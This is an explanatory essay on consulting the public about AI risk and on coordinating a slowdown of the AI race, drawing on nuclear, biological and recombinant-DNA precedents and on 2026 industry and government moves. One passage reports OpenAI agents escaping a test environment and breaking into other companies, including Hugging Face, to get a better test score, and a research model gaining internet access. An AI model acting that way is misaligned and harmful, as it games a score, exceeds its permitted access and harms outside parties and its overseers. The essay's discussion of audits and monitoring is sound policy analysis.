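To give the public a say, the American nanotechnology act of 2003 required the national nanotechnology program to hold regular public discussions through means such as "citizens' panels, consensus conferences, and educational events." A consensus conference, which Denmark had made popular, brings together about a dozen ordinary people who read about a technology, question experts and write a joint report.

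The largest American attempt to consult the public was the National Citizens' Technology Forum in March 2008, which researchers at Arizona State University and other universities organized with federal money. Seventy-four people in six states considered the use of nanotechnology and other new technologies to improve human abilities. They met for a weekend, questioned experts online over the next few weeks and met again to write their reports. They wanted stronger safety regulation and fair access, and they generally thought that treating the sick should come before enhancing the healthy.

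The forum showed that people with no training could discuss a difficult subject sensibly, but it had little visible effect on policy. The act did not require any official to read or answer the reports. By 2008 the program was spending about $1.5 billion a year, and nobody had asked the panels whether the United States should be trying to lead the world in nanotechnology.

France held a series of public meetings on nanotechnology around the country in 2009 and 2010. Protesters broke up several of them, arguing that the government had already decided to develop the technology and only wanted the public to accept it. Disrupting the meetings was rude, but people do have less reason to attend a meeting when its result cannot change anything. A government that wants useful advice should ask the public before it commits the money, and promise at least to explain publicly why it rejects any recommendation.

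### What polls can tell a government

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous uses of technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and former Obama adviser Susan Rice.

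The two conditions are separate, because a scientist could be satisfied that a system was safe while most people still did not want to live in a world it ran. But the statement does not specify how to measure public support or which public it means. A bare majority of Americans in one survey would be a weak basis for an irreversible decision.

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reported that 64 percent of American adults held this view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. The difference is too large to be due to sampling error.

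It is less clear what people would give up to slow AI down. Someone can think that AI is developing too fast and still prefer that to letting China get ahead, or to waiting longer for a new cancer drug. Answers about such trade-offs often change with the wording of the question, because many people have not thought about them before. Polls are better for measuring what a whole country thinks now, and citizens' panels for learning what people think after they have heard the arguments. Governments could ask a panel to consider the trade-offs and then poll a larger sample on its conclusions.

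Given a poll like AP-NORC's, officials who say they are racing on behalf of the American people should at least be able to explain why most of those people want a slower pace.

### Consent at home and danger abroad

If Americans changed their minds and voted overwhelmingly to race, they would have accepted the danger to themselves. But they make up only about 4 percent of the world's population, and if the project ended in extinction, the other 96 percent would die without having agreed to the risk. A vote in China would leave out more than four-fifths of humanity. People consent for themselves or through someone they have authorized, and Indians, for example, have not authorized the American Congress to consent for them.

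Countries often endanger foreigners, for example by burning coal, which warms the whole planet, but many people in low-lying countries think that is an injustice, so it is a weak precedent for racing. A supporter of racing could better argue that foreigners might want the race to go ahead. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, about 80 percent of Indonesians and 77 percent of Thais said that AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Giving everyone a say might therefore not lead to more caution. Indonesia and Thailand are also among the countries whose access to chips the United States restricted in November 2026, so their people may face the dangers of advanced AI with less than their share of its benefits.

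Giving every country a veto would stop the project almost as surely as giving every person one. For dangerous building projects, European countries use the Espoo Convention of 1991, which gives neighboring countries a say but no veto. A government planning something that could seriously harm its neighbors, such as a nuclear power station, must tell them, let their citizens comment and take the comments into account. In 2016 the convention's oversight committee found that Britain had broken it by failing to consult other countries properly about a new nuclear plant at Hinkley Point, and Britain then invited their comments.

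No similar rule exists for AI. Such a rule would not let Kenya stop an American company from training a model, and a company in a hurry would resent even the delay it caused. But it would require someone to tell Kenyans what the danger was and answer their objections before the training began.

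## How a race can be slowed

Consulting the people at risk can delay a dangerous project, but a race slows only if the competitors hold back. In most of the models, a limit that binds every competitor does far more good than restraint by one. To agree on such a limit, rivals must be able to state it precisely and check that the others are keeping to it. They also need a response to cheating and a reason to join.

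Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out what makes rivals more likely to cooperate. They consider two companies that each choose whether to develop AI responsibly. If both do, each gets a. If only one does, it gets b and its rival gets c. If neither does, each gets d. A company that puts the chance of its rival cooperating at p should cooperate when:

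pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

A company is therefore more likely to cooperate if it trusts its rival more (a higher p), gains more when both cooperate (a higher a), or loses less when only it cooperates (a higher b). It is also more likely to cooperate if it gains less by cheating (a lower c) or if the outcome is worse when both are careless (a lower d).

In the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, a is 3, b is 0, c is 4 and d is 1, so no amount of trust is enough. Suppose a penalty for cheating on a careful rival lowers c to 2:

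| Payoffs | How likely the rival must be to cooperate |
|---|---|
| The penalty alone | More than 50% |
| The penalty, and a rises from 3 to 5 | More than 25% |
| The penalty, and b rises from 0 to 0.5 | More than 33% |
| The penalty, and d falls from 1 to 0.5 | More than 33% |

Inspections help mainly by raising p. They can also raise b, because a company that quickly learns its rival is cheating can speed up again before it has lost much.

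Industries sometimes police themselves, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare a safety program run by American chemical companies with the inspections nuclear power companies carry out on each other. Most observers think the nuclear program works better, perhaps because a government regulator watches it and can punish companies that ignore it.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. Its inspectors could enter any country, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

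The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the ones they had, then work out the controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted.

The plan had a clear limit, thorough inspections and severe penalties, but it gave Stalin little reason to join. He would have had to open his mines and stop his project while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's version would have exposed the Americans, who would have disarmed with no way of knowing whether the Soviets were building bombs. Stalin would probably have refused any plan that let in foreign inspectors, but the Americans, who were ahead, had also proposed that the Soviets take most of the early risk.

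### The test ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958 and stopped testing while they talked. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

Inspections were the main obstacle to a nuclear test ban. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year, and Khrushchev was offering no more than three. That summer the negotiators left underground tests out of the ban and prohibited only those in the air, in space and under water. Each country could detect these from a distance, so no country had to let inspectors in.

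Both sides had good reasons to sign. Fallout was reaching everyone, and scientists were finding radioactive strontium in children's teeth. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous October. A country that kept the treaty risked little, because one secret test by a rival would not have changed the balance of power and any member could withdraw with three months' notice.

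The three countries stopped testing in the atmosphere, but France and China did not sign the treaty and tested there for years afterward. The arms race continued underground, where the United States carried out more tests than it had before the treaty. The ban greatly reduced a shared hazard without slowing the race much. It was still worthwhile, and it was possible because the negotiators accepted a limit they could verify instead of the broader one they wanted.

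### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into rules for the scientists it funded.

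Historians know of nobody who broke the pause. It lasted only seven months, and few laboratories could do the experiments. Their scientists mostly knew each other and depended on the same few agencies for funding. Nobody stood to lose more than some credit for a discovery.

The rules came under more pressure when several teams raced to make insulin in bacteria. In 1977 a team in San Francisco used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and started again. A Harvard team had to fly to a British military laboratory in 1978 for strict enough containment. The company Genentech and its partners won that year by building the human insulin gene from chemicals, which freed them from the strictest rules. A limit on one method can thus decide a race in favor of a team that uses a different one.

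### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. He could do so because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned countries from making or keeping germs and toxins in types or amounts that had no peaceful purpose. It provided for no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

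The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its program. It set up Biopreparat, an organization that employed tens of thousands of people and made real medicines as a cover. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed how large the program was. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program existed.

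Inspections might not have caught all this, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. But without inspections, neither side could prove it was honest. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled believing that the Americans were cheating too. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose drug companies' secrets.

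### AI companies ask to slow down

The leading AI companies began to call for restraint in 2026, as their models did more of the work of building new ones. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on June 4 Anthropic became the first of them to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to get a better score on the test.

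Later that month 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research could soon speed up beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

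This was a request for the ability to slow down, and people could sign it even if they disagreed about whether to use that ability. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

Amodei went further in a September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that the leading companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied within hours that "Dario is right," and Altman said that OpenAI would take similar steps.

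In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin explains why the rivals spoke of pacing rather than a pause. Many people in the industry consider an indefinite pause impractical because they think somebody will invent self-improving AI sooner or later. Martin doubted that any of the companies would slow down alone, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public and AI stocks fell after the essay appeared.

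OpenAI stopped some of its work because of accidents, not under any agreement. Altman said the July break-in had forced the company to pause training, and Axios reported in August that it was suspending some training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. At the end of September it canceled the release of a new model over safety concerns.

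These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a week or two and stay near the front. They provide little evidence about whether it could stop for a year, and no rule required OpenAI's rivals to wait.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and release the most capable models are supposed to have four layers of protection:

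- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The accord sets no limit on speed, so a company could pass every audit while developing AI as fast as it can. The accord is also voluntary, with no penalty for breaking it, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies had a reason to join, since Trump opposed new regulations and said companies should police themselves.

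Outside audits could still prevent accidents like OpenAI's, and the signers agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But no regulator backs the accord, so it resembles the chemical industry's program more than the nuclear industry's.

A private agreement among companies to slow down might also violate antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making deals that harm consumers. A court might see a joint delay of better products as such a deal, so the government would probably have to approve the agreement even if every company wanted it.

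### Talks with China

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks that September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

The White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," while the Chinese government called it a dialogue on AI. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, so the name doesn't mean that the talks are about machines far more capable than people.

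In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said work on an AI dialogue with China had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he hoped the channel would let each country promptly warn the other of serious incidents.

Neither government has agreed to slow down, but an emergency channel could come before any such agreement. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the nuclear test ban. Such a channel places no limits on either side, though it may give officials some practice in believing each other.

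### What a speed limit would measure

By late November the companies were discussing how to define a limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. AI companies first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, and models that predict better are usually more capable at other things. Pachocki wanted developers to agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

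*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. If negotiators were considering a minimum for this measure and a company were 0.03 above it, the company would have taken 16 months to reach it at the old rate but would take 10 weeks at the new one. Negotiators who wait until the limit seems urgent may find that every company has already passed it.

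Comparing companies is harder because they divide text differently into tokens, the pieces that models read. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides each word into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 1.2. A model that treats the word as one token has an average loss per token of 1.2, while one that splits it in two averages 0.6 and looks much better. Measuring the loss per character would remove this difference.

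A company could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that someone could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. This model would do terribly on any test text containing a Z, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it is. They think a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI.

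Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures too and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he warned that perplexity does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss after the first stage of training but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. A limit on the first stage would push companies toward reinforcement learning, much as the DNA rules helped the team that built its gene from chemicals.

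Limiting computing power would not be a simple substitute. Kaplan also wrote that outsiders usually overestimate how much computing power Anthropic uses to train its models, and that better methods have recently contributed more to progress than computing power has. A cap on computing power for a single training run could therefore miss much of what makes new models better.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with access like that of its own risk staff.

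Even a willing company may be reluctant to let those evaluators publish what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The outside evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative because it might help competitors. The drug companies' secrets caused the same difficulty in 2001. Inspectors could see everything and publish only whether a company kept to the limit, but rivals would then have to trust the inspectors.

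Amodei asked for a law in a second essay, published by the beginning of December. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its five principles, which include outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a speed limit to keep AI from improving itself without human control. A law could supply the penalties that the September accord lacks. But as of early December, the companies had not agreed on what the limit should be or how to measure it.

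### Would slowing down help China?

US House Speaker Mike Johnson said on September 15 that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge to China. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Bessent wanted companies to answer for what they built but also thought it important to stay ahead. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too.

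Johnson's objection applies to an American pause that China ignores, not to a limit that binds both countries. But China might refuse to join or cheat, so advocates of slowing down need to say how much the United States could safely slow down alone.

In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, published by the research group Forethought in October, Parrack (2026) argues that the US could slow its AI research and keep most of its advantage. Parrack reasons that the main US advantage is computing power, which is about nine times China's, while its lead in research is only a few months.

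A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. If both had equally good AI, the American company could match its rival's pace with about 29 percent of its computing power. If it used 57 percent, or twice what its rival has, its research would still be about 1.4 times as fast, and it could use the rest for safety and security.

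Parrack also considers what each country could do with the AI it already has. Suppose the United States has 9 units of computing power and China has 1. If each spends 0.5 on research, the United States has 8.5 left for running AI in its economy and armed forces, while China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If four American companies each had to match China's research separately, the ratio would still be 14 to 1.

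This is a good answer to the claim that any slowdown would give China the lead, but it depends on the United States keeping its computing advantage. Rhodium Group's estimates for 2030 ranged from three to 17 times China's computing power. China could also steal or copy American models, though Parrack replies that a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security. He also suggests that pacing might lose no time overall, because accidents have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. This argument is weaker, because a slowdown long enough to solve hard safety problems could last for years.

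### Protection and containment

Some critics think the companies want to hold back their competitors. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture," meaning that companies get the government to write rules that protect them. Global Times quoted a researcher at Fudan University who expected audits and safety tests to burden small companies more than large ones. The newspaper also noted that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plan to sell shares, and that Anthropic had not slowed its own work.

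The point about audits is fair, and a law could address it by exempting companies whose models are far behind the best. A speed limit, by contrast, would hold back the leaders first and give everyone else time to catch up. Anthropic's failure to slow down on its own is weak evidence of bad faith, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would keep going whether or not it was sincere. A better test is whether the companies support a law that would cost them money.

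Chinese commentators mostly saw an attempt to contain their country. Global Times belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, so the experts it quotes are not a fair sample, but their argument deserves an answer. One of them, Ma Jihua, told Qi that American companies were nervous because Chinese models were improving fast, and that each company wanted the others to slow down while it kept going. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned that "fear-mongering" and confrontation would hurt efforts to govern AI.

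Amodei gave Chinese officials reason for suspicion. In the same essay, he called for continued limits on selling advanced chips to China and said democracies must keep their lead. He then proposed bringing China under similar limits on the pace of development. This could look to them like the Baruch Plan, with the leader asking its rival to stop while keeping its own advantage.

The Forethought estimate makes this problem worse. If the United States could slow its research and still run 17 times as much AI, American officials might be reassured, but Chinese officials would see a reason to refuse the deal. China would probably want something in return, such as more chips or a share of the benefits. Amodei would be reluctant to give it chips because he regards a Chinese lead as a grave danger.

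### Pausing out of self-interest

Roussel and colleagues argue that two countries might pause without liking or trusting each other. In their model, described earlier, a safe victory is worth 1 and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. For two evenly matched countries, their formulas give these cutoffs for the harm from a catastrophe:

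| Situation | Both race if the harm is below | Both pause, even without trust, if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| A safe defeat is worth 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The winner takes everything, but the technology is twice as uncertain | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the cutoffs, each country will pause if it expects the other to. Promising to share the benefits of AI would reduce the gain from winning, which could make a pause easier to reach.

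A race with a clear leader is harder to slow. Suppose one country would have an 88 percent chance of winning if both raced or both paused, and the winner takes everything. Once the harm passes 1.4, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The country behind keeps racing until the harm passes 3.6, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this situation subversion.

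Anyone who thinks human extinction is at least nine times as bad as winning is good should find the upper cutoffs easy to accept. But a "pause" in the model is closer to careful development than to a ban. A country that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and if both pause, one of them still wins safely. A government that expected a real halt to mean certain defeat would need to fear catastrophe more before it stopped alone.

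Governments also act on the danger they perceive. Roussel and colleagues think concern is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed, and a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed in Britain that November. The accidents of 2026 have probably raised concern further, but American officials responded to them with voluntary audits and a channel for emergencies, which suggests they did not think the danger was great enough to justify slowing down.
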